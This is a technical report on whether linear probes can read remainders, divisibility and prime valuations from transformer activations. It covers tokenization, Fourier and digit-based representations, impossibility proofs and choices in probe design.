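# Linear probes for divisibility, valuation and remainders in transformer activations

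## What are divisibility, valuation and a linear probe?

A linear probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers fit to the activations of a trained neural network, which are the lists of numbers the network computes between input and output. If the probe correctly predicts some quantity on examples it was not trained on, the activations hold that quantity in an easily readable form. Researchers use probes on transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, to find out what these models represent about words, places, board games and numbers. This report covers probes for three things from elementary number theory: the remainder when one whole number is divided by another, divisibility (whether that remainder is zero), and valuation (how many times a given prime can be divided out of a number). Researchers have probed for remainders far more often than for valuations,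 and a finding about one does not carry over to the other.

### The three quantities

The remainder n mod m is what is left of n after subtracting as many whole copies of m as fit. Since 72 = 10 · 7 + 2, the remainder 72 mod 7 is 2. Numbers that share a remainder form a residue class, so 2, 9, 16 and 72 are in the same class modulo 7, and there are seven such classes.

An integer n is divisible by m when the remainder, n mod m, is 0. For example, 72 is divisible by 8 but not by 7. Divisibility is a yes-or-no property, so it gives much less information than the remainder. None of 71, 72 and 73 is divisible by 7, but their remainders are 1, 2 and 3.

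The valuation v_p(n), for a prime p, is the largest k for which p^k divides n, or in other words the exponent of p in the prime factorization. Because 72 = 2^3 · 3^2, we have v_2(72) = 3, v_3(72) = 2 and v_5(72) = 0. One identity ties the valuation to divisibility:

v_p(n) = Σ_{k≥1} 1[p^k divides n]

The bracket is 1 when the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise. If p^k divides n, then every lower power of p does too, so the true statements all come first and counting them gives the largest k. For n = 72 and p = 2 the count runs like this:

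| Power of 2 | 72 mod that power | Does it divide 72? | Running count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | yes | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | yes | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | no | 3 |
| 32 | 8 | no | 3 |

The last column stays at 3 for every higher power. The table also shows that a remainder can determine a valuation, since any number with n mod 16 = 8 has v_2(n) = 3. A valuation does not always determine the remainder, because v_2(n) = 0 means only that n is odd, which leaves eight possible remainders modulo 16.

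Remainders and valuations also differ in how their values are distributed over the integers. Each remainder modulo 10 occurs exactly 100 times among the integers from 0 to 999. High valuations are much rarer than low ones. Among the integers from 1 to 999, 500 have v_2 = 0, 250 have v_2 = 1, and only one, 512, has v_2 = 9. Zero has no finite valuation, because every power of p divides it.

### How an integer enters a transformer

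A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. The transformer first replaces each token with a learned vector called an embedding. The number 72 has its own embedding only if the tokenizer keeps it as a single token.

The older approach split numbers into tokens based on frequency. Byte pair encoding starts from single characters and keeps merging the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, show that many three-digit strings had no token of their own in GPT-3, with little pattern to which ones were missing. For example, 710 might have a token while 711 did not. Most later tokenizers split numbers by a rule instead.

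The Llama 3 tokenizer encodes every integer from 0 to 999 as a single token and splits longer integers into groups of three digits. The single-token integers are the cleanest setting for a probe because each has one vector, with no surrounding text. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study these thousand embeddings in *Convergent Evolution*. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's recent open models also have a token for every string of one to three digits, while PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen family give each digit its own token.

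Llama 3.1 8B groups digits from the left, as *IGC* (2025) reports, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, and the place value of the first token depends on how many digits follow. In this number, 830 stands for 830 · 10^4, which contributes 2 to the remainder modulo 7. If the number had one more digit at the end, the same token would stand for 830 · 10^5 and contribute 6. A model with this tokenizer must therefore determine the length of the number before it can compute the remainder. The direction of grouping also affects addition. When Singh and Strouse used commas to force GPT-3.5 (the March 2023 version) to group from the right, its accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers rose from 75.6% to 97.8%.

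*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) formalizes grouping digits from the right as a change of base. If a tokenizer cuts base-p digits into chunks of c, the chunks are digits in base p^c. For example, 13215 becomes [13, 215], a two-digit number in base 1000. One token per digit is base 10, and one token per integer amounts to a base larger than any number in use.

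Researchers who train a small transformer from scratch can choose the base in which numbers are written. The choice matters a lot for valuations, because v_p(n) is the number of zeros at the end of n in base p. For example, 72 is 1001000 in binary, so v_2(72) = 3, and it is 2200 in base 3, so v_3(72) = 2. Neither valuation can be read directly from the decimal form.

Tokenization also changes what a model has to compute. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a model with a single token for 347 must compute all three digits of that answer in one pass, while a model that writes 3, 4 and 7 as separate tokens needs to compute only the next digit in each pass. Even if a probe finds the full remainder in the first kind of model, the second kind may not represent it.

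### The residual stream

After the embedding step the model keeps one vector at each token position, and each layer adds to it. This running vector is the residual stream, a way of looking at transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the stream for token x_i at position i begins as

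h_i^(0) = emb(x_i) + pos(i)

and layer l updates it by

h_i^(l) = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^(l) + m_i^(l).

Here emb(x_i) is the token's embedding and pos(i) is a vector for its position. The term a is the output of the attention block, which uses the streams at position i and all earlier positions. The term m is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a two-layer network with a nonlinear step between the layers. This block takes h_i^(l−1) + a_i^(l) as input and uses no other position, so only attention can move information between tokens.

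Suppose a model reads 72 as the two tokens 7 and 2. At the position of the 2, the vector h^(0) is the same as it would be for 42, so it can show that the number is even but not whether it is divisible by 4, since 72 is and 42 is not. The first attention block can bring in information about the 7, and the MLP block can then combine the two digits. The last digit is therefore the earliest position at which the stream can reflect the whole number. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) placed their probes there in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* to predict the size of each number in an addition problem.

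Since the layers only add, the stream at any depth is the sum of everything written so far. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, draw the useful consequence: any linear function of the stream splits into one contribution per component. For a weight vector w and a stream after L layers,

w · h^(L) = w · h^(0) + Σ_{l=1..L} (w · a^(l) + w · m^(l)).

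A researcher can therefore ask which block supplied the information that a probe detects, and can also fit separate probes to h, a and m. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) did this in Llama 3 8B to detect whether a prompt contradicted what the model had learned in training. Beyond layer 14, the probes on a and m did clearly worse than those on h, which suggests that the later blocks no longer added this information to the stream, although the stream still carried it.

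### What a linear probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its standard form. At a chosen layer, the probe takes the activation h and computes

softmax(W h + b),

where W is a matrix with one row per class and b a vector of offsets. Each row yields a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates as a score for its class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b. The model stays frozen, and Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

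For remainders modulo 7, the matrix has seven rows, one for each remainder. Divisibility by 7 needs only one weighted sum and a cut-off. A probe for the valuation k can have one class for each value of k, use regression to predict k as a number, or, following the identity above, consist of a separate divisibility probe for each power of p.

Linear probes give informative results because they are restricted to weighted sums. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the same kind of file printed as raw hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to react. Similarly, if a model has a distinct vector for each of a thousand integers, a lookup table with a thousand entries can return every remainder, divisor and valuation correctly, whatever the vectors look like. The information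 is therefore trivially present, and the useful question is whether a simple rule can extract it correctly for integers that were not used to fit the rule. For example, a remainder modulo m is easy to read when the vector contains Fourier features, which are coordinates that repeat each time n grows by m. A large nonlinear probe would make the result harder to interpret because, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes, it may learn the task by itself.

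Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the claim that a feature is linearly represented has a definite meaning only for a given model, location, feature and set of inputs. On their definition, a feature y is linearly represented in the activation h at that location if some W and b exist for which the expected loss between W h + b and y stays within a tolerance fixed beforehand. "Language models represent parity" is therefore too broad, and would have to be narrowed to, for example, a statement about the parity of the integers 0 to 999 in the embeddings of one named model.

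A probe's failure needs the same careful interpretation, because it may depend on how the labels are defined. Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty never exceeded 75% accuracy. With the same activations, accuracy reached 99.6% when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was. Similarly, if a probe for n mod 7 fails, a linear probe could still read a closely related quantity.

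A good probe score also doesn't establish that the model uses the quantity. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to the procedure, which trains the probe separately from the model and doesn't involve the model's original task after collecting the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that later layers may never use the property. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. A probe recovers the count from final-layer activations, although replacing them no longer alters the answer. Replacing middle-layer activations does alter the answer, although a probe recovers little of the count from them. Showing that the output depends on the probed information requires changing the activations.

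### Why arithmetic suits probing

Much early probing looked for grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, in datasets that people had annotated. Arithmetic labels don't need annotators, because a few lines of code can compute v_2(n) or n mod 7 for any n. These labels have no errors or borderline cases, so bad labels can't explain a probe's mistakes.

Examples are just as easy to generate. Zhu and colleagues created addition problems with numbers from two to ten digits long, a thousand for each length, and kept a tenth for validation and a tenth for testing. Nanda and colleagues could likewise train on 3.5 million synthetic Othello games. But a tokenizer with single tokens for 0 to 999 provides only a thousand number embeddings. A probe with several thousand weights per class can fit a thousand training labels of almost any kind, so only its score on held-out integers means much.

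Researchers can also list the arithmetic steps a model might take and probe for each one. Reading a decimal number from the left, one can keep a running remainder r modulo 7 and replace it with (10r + d) mod 7 at each new digit d. For 72 the sequence is 0, 2. For 8302080 it is 1, 6, 4, 0, 0, 1, 3, and each of these values is a target for a probe at the matching digit. For a valuation, the natural targets are the results of successive tests for divisibility by p, p^2, p^3 and so on. A model may get its answers by another route, in which case these probes should detect little.

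This report covers whether a linear probe can recover divisibility, valuation and remainders, and how accurately it does so from embeddings, across layers, and in models trained on number theory. It also covers whether a high score reflects the quantity itself or something correlated with it, what attention contributes, and whether the model's answer depends on the information the probe recovers.

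## Which of these quantities can a linear probe read in principle?

A linear probe can only take weighted sums of an activation's coordinates, so what it can read depends on what those coordinates are. Three cases cover most proposals for how a network might represent a number: the bare value n as one coordinate, Fourier features, and additive digit features. Each makes some of the quantities easy for a linear probe to read and others impossible. Formulas and proofs below that have no cited source are original to this report.

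### The bare value of n

If the activation holds only the value of n, a yes-or-no probe computes wn + b and compares the result with a cut-off, which splits the number line at a single point. Both even and odd numbers lie on each side of any such point, so the probe cannot tell them apart.

A probe for n mod T has T scores, each a straight line in n. The highest of T straight lines changes at most T − 1 times as n grows, so the probe cuts the integers into at most T unbroken runs and gives each run one label. Fu and colleagues derive a limit on accuracy from this. Any T consecutive integers contain each remainder exactly once, so a run's label is right for one integer in T, apart from at most one extra hit at each boundary. For the integers 0 to N − 1, with N a multiple of T, accuracy is at most

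1/T + (T − 1)/N.

For the last digit of the integers 0 to 999 the limit is 10.9%, and guessing gives 10%.

*Continuous Optimization for p-adic Models* (Salazar, Kanevsky and colleagues, 2026) tests classifiers on the integers 0 to 3599, with 60% used for training, 20% for tuning the learning rate and the rest for testing. Ordinary linear classifiers given the raw number averaged 24.5% accuracy on n mod 4 and 11.0% on n mod 9, where guessing gives 25% and 11.1%.

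Nonlinear classifiers have trouble with raw numbers too. In *Classification of Integers Based on Residue Classes via Modern Deep Learning Algorithms*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a network with layers of 64 and 32 neurons to tell odd from even integers up to 2^32 − 1. Its accuracy was about 50%. Automated machine-learning products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft also failed on the raw integers. These classifiers failed because of training, whereas the limit on linear probes applies however well they are trained.

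Valuations are no easier to read. The first eight values of v_2(n), starting at n = 1, are 0, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 3. A probe that labels a long run of consecutive integers 0 is right about half the time, and one that labels the run 1 is right about a quarter of the time, so a probe can hardly do better than answering 0 for every n.

A weighted sum of n tracks the size of n, which has almost nothing to do with its remainders. Salazar and colleagues also trained classifiers that compute with p-adic numbers, a number system in which two integers are close when a high power of p divides their difference. In the 2-adic numbers, 0 is closer to 64 than to 1. A 2-adic classifier can compute x/2 and answer "even" when the valuation v_2(x/2) is at least 0, which is always correct. These classifiers reached 100% accuracy with the matching prime (2 for n mod 4, 3 for n mod 9) and stayed at chance with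 the wrong one. This doesn't help an ordinary probe, because the classifier's decision rule already contains a valuation.

### Fourier features

Fourier features repeat, so they suit remainders much better. Divisibility by m is exactly a weighted sum of cosines:

1[m divides n] = (1/m) Σ_{j=0}^{m−1} cos(2πjn/m)

If m divides n, every angle is a whole number of turns, every cosine is 1, and the sum is m. Otherwise the angles point in directions spaced evenly around the circle and the cosines cancel to 0. For m = 3, the terms j = 1 and j = 2 are equal, and the formula shortens to

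1[3 divides n] = 1/3 + (2/3) cos(2πn/3),

which is 1 for n = 72 and 0 for n = 71 and n = 73.

Replacing n by n − r turns this into a test for the remainder r. Since cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, the new test is still a weighted sum, now of sines as well as cosines. A linear probe can therefore read every remainder modulo m if the activation contains cos(2πjn/m) and sin(2πjn/m) for each j from 1 to m/2, rounded down. The features with j above 1, which complete j cycles as n grows by m, are called harmonics.

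Wu and colleagues confirmed this with very little data. They computed these features for 200 integers up to 2^32 − 1, fitted a linear regression to 150 of them and tested it on the other 50. It recovered every remainder modulo 3 and modulo 7. For modulo 3 the fitted formula was, after rounding,

n mod 3 = 1 − 0.577 sin(2πn/3) − cos(2πn/3).

Removing the cosines reduced accuracy to 32%. Much of that drop comes from using regression. The sine is 0 for remainder 0, 0.87 for remainder 1 and −0.87 for remainder 2, so a regression on the sine alone has to put its prediction for remainder 0 halfway between its predictions for 1 and 2. Its best fit predicts 1, 0.5 and 1.5 for remainders 0, 1 and 2. A three-class probe would separate the same three values perfectly, because it can divide a line into three intervals and assign them to the classes in any order.

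The valuation follows from the identity in the previous section, which counts how many powers of p divide n. The count has to stop at some limit K, since a probe has finitely many weights:

min(v_p(n), K) = Σ_{k=1}^{K} (1/p^k) Σ_{j=0}^{p^k−1} cos(2πjn/p^k)

The capped valuation is therefore linear in features with periods p, p^2, and so on up to p^K, together with their harmonics. For p = 2 and K = 3 the terms collect into

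min(v_2(n), 3) = 7/8 + (7/8) cos(πn) + (3/4) cos(πn/2) + (1/4) [cos(πn/4) + cos(3πn/4)].

At n = 72 every cosine is 1 and the total is 3. At n = 70 the values are 1, −1, 0 and 0, and the total is 1. The total has no sine terms because n and −n have the same valuation. Remainders 1 and 7 modulo 8 differ only in their sines, so an activation that contained only the cosines would let a probe read the valuation but not the remainder.

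To read v_2 exactly for all integers from 1 to 999, the formula needs a cap of K = 9 and 256 different cosines. With only a thousand integers to fit, such a probe is not far from a lookup table. A cap of 3 needs only four cosines, but it replaces every valuation above 3 with 3, which makes the value too low for 62 of the 999 integers.

### One circle at a time

The formulas above use all the harmonics of a period. Many analyses of networks look at a single pair, cos(2πn/m) and sin(2πn/m), which places the integers at m evenly spaced points on a circle. A straight line can still cut off any one of those points from the others. The score cos(2π(n − r)/m) is 1 when n has remainder r, and at most cos(2π/m) for every other remainder. The gap between the two is

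1 − cos(2π/m),

or 0.69 for m = 5, 0.19 for m = 10 and 0.002 for m = 100. For large m it shrinks in proportion to 1/m². A small amount of noise in the activations would make a remainder modulo 100 unreadable from one circle, although without noise the probe would be perfect.

Adding harmonics widens the gap between the correct remainder's score and the next highest score. With all the harmonics, the correct remainder scores 1 and every other remainder scores 0, for any m. For m = 10, if each coordinate carries independent noise of the same size, the gap relative to the noise in the score is about 2.4 with all the harmonics, which take nine coordinates, and 0.19 with one circle, which takes two.

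A circle does not make the divisors of its own period readable. On the circle of period 10, even and odd points alternate:

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, and back to 0.

Even and odd points alternate around the circle, and a straight line can only cut off an unbroken arc, so no line can separate the five even points from the five odd ones. A line can label at most six of the ten points correctly, for example by cutting off 0 and calling everything else odd. A probe on these two coordinates could therefore read the last digit of n perfectly and still fail at parity, even though the last digit determines parity. Getting parity from the digit probe means choosing the highest of ten scores and then looking up whether that digit is even, which is not a linear rule.

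Parity needs a feature of period 2, cos(πn), which is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. Divisibility by 5 needs a circle of period 5, which has two coordinates. Together, these three coordinates give the last digit more clearly than the period-10 circle does. If the score adds the parity match to the period-5 match with equal weight, the gap between the correct digit and the next best is 0.69. After adjusting for the extra noise that a longer weight vector picks up, the gap is 0.49, still more than twice the single circle's 0.19. This matters for language models because the generalized helix that *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) fits to them combines a linear coordinate with separate circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

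Fu and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind. If the embeddings have no Fourier component at period T or its harmonics, all residue classes modulo T have the same average embedding. Any weighted sum then has the same average in every class, so no linear probe can separate the classes completely. They state the theorem more strongly, claiming that no linear probe can do better than chance. The period-10 circle is a counterexample to this stronger claim, since it has no component of period 2 but a line can still classify parity correctly for 60% of integers.

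They also prove that having the component is not enough. Their example is a one-dimensional embedding,

e(n) = A (n mod T) + B ⌊n/T⌋,

where the last factor counts how many whole copies of T fit into n. The constant A sets how far apart the residue classes are and B sets how much each class spreads out. With T = 10, A = 5 and B = 0.03, the integers 0 to 999 fall into ten clean clusters and a linear probe reads the last digit. With B = 31 the classes interleave along the line, and the probe can't exceed 10.9%. The Fourier power at period 10 and its harmonics is identical in the two cases. The bare value of n is the case A = 1, B = 10. A spike in the Fourier spectrum of a model's embeddings is consequently no guarantee that a probe will work.

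### Additive digit features

A network that reads a number digit by digit may represent it as a sum of one vector per digit:

e(n) = f_0(d_0) + f_1(d_1) + f_2(d_2) + …

Here d_0 is the last digit, d_1 the one before it, and each f_i can assign any vector to any digit. Because a probe takes weighted sums, its score also splits into one term per digit:

s(n) = b + g_0(d_0) + g_1(d_1) + g_2(d_2) + …

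The most flexible version is a one-hot encoding, which has a coordinate for each possible digit at each place, equal to 1 if that digit is present and 0 otherwise. This encoding allows any choice of the functions g_i. If a linear probe can't read a quantity from one-hot digits, it can't read that quantity from any other additive digit representation.

Storing each digit as a single coordinate from 0 to 9 is more restrictive, since even and odd digits alternate along that coordinate. Wu and colleagues gave a small neural network decimal digits in this form, and it reached 86.4% accuracy at telling odd numbers from even ones, compared with 100% when the digits were binary.

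In base p, p^k divides n exactly when the last k digits of n are all 0, and a linear probe can test this by counting how many of those digits are nonzero. It can also read the remainder modulo p^k by scoring each possible remainder on how many of its k digits match the last k digits of n. The correct remainder scores k, and every other remainder scores at most k − 1. Salazar and colleagues tested one-hot digits on the same tasks as the raw numbers, using the last eight binary digits for n mod 4 and the last eight base-3 digits for n mod 9. Both linear classifiers reached 100%. They did not test binary digits on n mod 9 or base-3 digits on n mod 4.

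The valuation is also readable in base p, provided the probe uses classes. For p = 2 and a cap of 3, take the score

u = 4d_0 + 2d_1 + d_2.

If u is 4 or more, the last digit is 1 and the valuation is 0. The valuation is 1 if u is 2 or 3, 2 if u is 1, and at least 3 if u is 0. The four classes occupy consecutive intervals of u, so a linear classifier can separate them. A linear regression that predicts the valuation as a number can't be exact from the digits alone, because d_1 should matter only when d_0 is 0, and an additive score can't make one digit's effect depend on another. The best least-squares fit gives every multiple of 8 the value 2.25, which rounds to 2 when the correct answer is 3. Regression is exact with the full set of Fourier features.

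In base 10, divisibility by 3 or by 4 is impossible to read from additive digit features. Four numbers are enough to prove it. Both 3 and 4 divide 60 and 72, and neither divides 62 or 70. The first pair uses the tens digits 6 and 7 and the units digits 0 and 2, and so does the second pair. Adding up the scores gives

s(60) + s(72) = s(62) + s(70).

If some threshold t separated the multiples from the rest, the scores of 60 and 72 would each be at least t and would sum to at least 2t. The scores of 62 and 70 would each be below t and would sum to less than 2t. But the two sums are equal, so there is no such threshold.

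The same obstacle prevents a linear classifier from computing XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. *Learning with the p-adics* (Martins, 2025) extends the comparison to the number of inputs that are on. Real-valued linear classifiers can test whether this number is at most c, but not whether it has a given remainder modulo p^n. Linear classifiers over the p-adic numbers can test the remainder but not the upper bound.

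This limit applies to the rule that an integer is a multiple of 3 when its digit sum is. A probe can easily compute the digit sum, but testing whether that sum is a multiple of 3 is the bare-value problem again. An experiment by Wu and colleagues is consistent with this. They gave BERT, a pretrained transformer from Google, the decimal digits of each integer and asked for the remainder modulo 3. Accuracy was about 33%, or chance level. When they appended the digit sum, BERT's accuracy rose to 100%, but the other neural networks they tested did not reach 100%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to BERT's embeddings, which had a separate 768-coordinate vector for each possible sum. Separate vectors remove the need to find a pattern along the number line.

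A linear probe for the full remainder also fails on the additive representation. Take the nine numbers whose tens and units digits are each 0, 1 or 2. Their scores for the correct remainder modulo 3 have the same total as their scores for the next remainder, counting 0 as the next after 2. This is because each digit at each place contributes once to each remainder's score in both totals. A perfect probe would score the correct remainder higher for every number, so the first total would have to be larger.

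These proofs rule out perfect probes, but fairly accurate ones are still possible. For example, an additive score can classify a number as divisible by 4 when its tens digit is even and its units digit is 0, 4 or 8. This rule produces no false positives. It correctly classifies 60 but misses 72. Over all pairs of final digits, it is right 90% of the time, the highest accuracy an additive score can reach, compared with 75% for always answering no. A probe that reaches 90% on divisibility by 4 may therefore be using digits that the model has not combined at all.

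### How the base changes the answer

A quantity needs no interaction between digits when it depends on one digit, or on several digits that must each meet a separate condition. A linear probe can therefore read divisibility by 20 in base 10, where the units digit must be 0 and the tens digit must be even. It cannot read divisibility by 4 in the same way, because the tens digit determines which units digits qualify.

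The same reasoning applies to tokens that hold several digits. If the tokenizer groups digits in threes from the right, the last token alone determines whether the number is divisible by 8 or 125, since both divide 1000. Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left, so the last token may hold a single digit. In that case, even divisibility by 4 depends on the last two tokens.

A network does not always learn every feature that its representation permits. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on six-digit addition in three bases and probed the number embeddings. The probes recovered remainders perfectly modulo 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and modulo 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16 they stayed at chance, although the last digit determines parity there too. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that 10 and 15 are each products of two different primes, which lets a network split digit addition into two smaller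 independent problems, while 16 = 2^4 does not split in this way. This fits all three cases, but only one of the bases is a prime power, so the explanation needs more tests.

The table gives the answers for additive digit features in bases 2, 8 and 10. "Yes" means that the digits must interact before a linear probe can be perfect. Most "yes" entries include two divisible numbers followed by two that are not divisible. The two pairs have the same digits at each place, so the argument used for 60 and 72 applies. For the valuations, "no" means that a probe with one class per value can read them up to any fixed cap. The last row is the number of zeros at the end of n in decimal, which equals the smaller of v_2(n) and v_5(n). It is not strictly a valuation because 10 isn't prime.

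| Quantity | Base 2 | Base 8 | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | No: last digit | No: last digit | No: last digit |
| Divisible by 4 | No: last two digits are 0 | No: last digit is 0 or 4 | Yes: 60, 72 and 62, 70 |
| Divisible by 5 | Yes: 0, 5 and 1, 4 | Yes: 5, 10 and 2, 13 | No: last digit |
| Divisible by 3 | Yes: 0, 3 and 1, 2 | Yes: 3, 9 and 1, 11 | Yes: 60, 72 and 62, 70 |
| Divisible by 7 | Yes: 0, 7 and 3, 4 | Yes: 7, 14 and 6, 15 | Yes: 14, 21 and 11, 24 |
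| v_2 | No: zeros at the end | No: zeros at the end and last nonzero digit | Yes, once the cap is 2 or more (divisibility by 4) |
| v_5 | Yes, already for divisibility by 5 | Yes, already for divisibility by 5 | Yes, once the cap is 2 or more: 25, 50 and 20, 55 |
| v_10 | Yes: 0, 10 and 2, 8 | Yes: 10, 20 and 12, 18 | No: zeros at the end |

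## How is a probe for divisibility, valuation or remainders built?

To build a probe, a researcher chooses how to label each integer, where in the network to read the activations, and what kind of rule to fit between the activations and the labels. A difference in any one of these choices can make two probes for the same quantity in the same model disagree.

### What to label

The labels are easy to compute, but choosing which integer to label is harder. The prompt "27+45=" has two operands, a = 27 and b = 45, and their sum is 72. Both operands are odd but the sum is divisible by 8, so a finding about one integer doesn't apply to the others. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, therefore fit separate probes to the remainders of a, b and a + b.

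Many researchers fit the same probe for a range of moduli, because a high score for one modulus means more when most other moduli have low scores. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads that turn a token such as 3 into its successor, 4, fits one probe for each modulus from 2 to 25 on the tokens for 0 to 500. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) fits probes for every period from 1 to 150 to the sums that Llama 3.1 8B computes.

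The label can also be a single digit. In base B, the digit D places from the right end, counting the last digit as place 0, is

⌊n / B^D⌋ mod B.

The last digit is the remainder modulo B, but the other digits are not remainders of n. For example, the tens digit of 72 is 7, while 72 mod 100 is 72. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) uses a linear probe for each step of this formula in a transformer that takes n, B and D as input. For n = 8302, B = 10 and D = 2, the targets are 100, 83.02, 83 and 3. The paper also regresses each target on the three input numbers to measure how well a linear rule predicts it without the network.

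### Which activations to read

If every integer has its own token, the probe can use that token's embedding. When a number spans several tokens, the last one is the natural place to probe. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, prompted Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with single numbers up to 2000 and read the last position at each layer. They left the first layers out of their averages because a model needs several layers to move information from a number's earlier tokens to the last position.

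In a prompt such as "a+b=", the activations at the last token of a can't contain any information about the sum, because the model has not yet processed b. Barman and colleagues read the activations at the last token of a, the last token of b, and the position where the answer begins. Feucht and colleagues read them at the equals sign, the last token of the prompt, as did Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*.

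The equals sign is a good position to probe for the answer, but the activations there may no longer encode the operands' remainders. If the model writes one digit per token, they may not encode the whole answer either. Sun and colleagues studied such a model, Gemma 2 2B, and probed for the hundreds digit of the sum, which the model writes first. If a parity probe failed at the equals sign, the model might still represent parity two tokens later, when it predicts the last digit.

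Another option is to average over all positions. Gomezjurado (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, did this in transformers trained on one step of the Collatz map, which sends n to n/2 if n is even and to 3n + 1 if n is odd. One part of the network, the encoder, reads the digits of n. For a number with L digits, the probe's input is

z = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_L) / L,

where h_j is the encoder's final activation at digit j. This gives one vector of fixed size for numbers of any length, but it discards the order of the positions. If each h_j depended only on its own digit, 27 and 72 would have the same average, although one is odd and the other even. An encoder can avoid this problem, because its activations also depend on position and on the other digits.

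Averaging activations over L positions divides any signal that is present at only one position by L. Gomezjurado used integers up to 10,000, which have up to five digits in base 8 and up to 14 in binary, so the dilution depends on both the number and the base. Joining the activations end to end would avoid this dilution, but the probe would then need L times as many weights, and numbers of different lengths would have to be aligned.

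The text around the numbers in a probe's training data also affects where the probe works. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, trained probes for a number's value on ordinary sentences about topics such as medicine and cooking, and on artificial arithmetic prompts. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes trained on sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did not work well on sentences.

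### Scaling and regularization

The embeddings in Fu and colleagues' 300-million-parameter transformers have 1,024 coordinates, more than the number of integers available for training. A linear rule can then fit almost any labels, so researchers add a penalty on large weights, λ‖w‖², to the error that the fit minimizes. The penalty favours rules that leave a wide gap between the classes.

The penalty's effect depends on the scale of each coordinate. A periodic signal in a coordinate that varies little needs a large weight, so the penalty discourages the probe from using it. Standardization puts all coordinates on the same scale:

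z_j = (x_j − mean_j) / sd_j

The means and standard deviations should come from the training integers alone. The drawback is that standardization also enlarges coordinates that contain mostly noise.

Barman and colleagues set λ to 0.01, and Sun and colleagues used 0.1 for their linear regression. These values are hard to compare across models. If every activation were ten times larger, weights one tenth the size would give the same predictions with a hundredth of the penalty.

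Some experiments later use the fitted weights to edit the model. Gomezjurado takes the direction u = w/‖w‖ from a parity probe to remove it from the activations. If the probe used standardized inputs, the weight on raw coordinate j is w_j / sd_j, where sd_j is that coordinate's standard deviation, and u should be computed from these converted weights.

### Probes for divisibility and remainders

For divisibility, the standard choice is binary logistic regression,

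P(m divides n) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(w·x + b)}),

which gives "yes" when w·x + b is above 0. For the full remainder modulo T, the usual probe is softmax regression, with one score w_r · x + b_r for each remainder r. Fu and colleagues fit this probe to number embeddings, as does *Successor Heads* to MLP activations.

Softmax regression on remainders and a binary probe for divisibility can each succeed where the other fails. If the activation contains only sin(2πn/3), softmax regression can distinguish all three remainders modulo 3, as the previous section showed, but a binary probe for divisibility by 3 fails because the multiples of 3 lie between the other two classes. If the activation contains only cos(2πn/3), the values for remainders 0, 1 and 2 are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The binary probe then identifies multiples of 3 perfectly, but no probe can distinguish remainder 1 from remainder 2.

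Instead of classifying directly, a probe can predict Fourier features. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the weights, finds the W and b that minimize

Σ_n ‖W x_n + b − φ(n)‖² + λ‖W‖², where φ(n) = (cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)).

The probe predicts a point in the plane and returns the remainder r whose anchor φ(r), at angle 2πr/T, is nearest to it. Barman and colleagues use this design for the moduli 2, 5, 10 and 100. Feucht and colleagues fit the sine and cosine as two separate regressions for each period.

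This is a circular probe. Levy and Geva fit a similar one without an offset or a penalty, and convert the predicted point (u, v) to an angle:

predicted remainder = (T / 2π) · angle(u, v), rounded to the nearest whole number, with T counted as 0.

They describe circular representations as nonlinear. The rounded prediction is nevertheless one that a linear classifier can make. All the anchors are equally far from the origin, so the nearest anchor is the one with the highest score

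s_r = u cos(2πr/T) + v sin(2πr/T).

Since u and v are weighted sums of the activation's coordinates, so is s_r. A circular probe is therefore a softmax probe with restricted weights, in which two weight vectors determine the scores of all T remainders.

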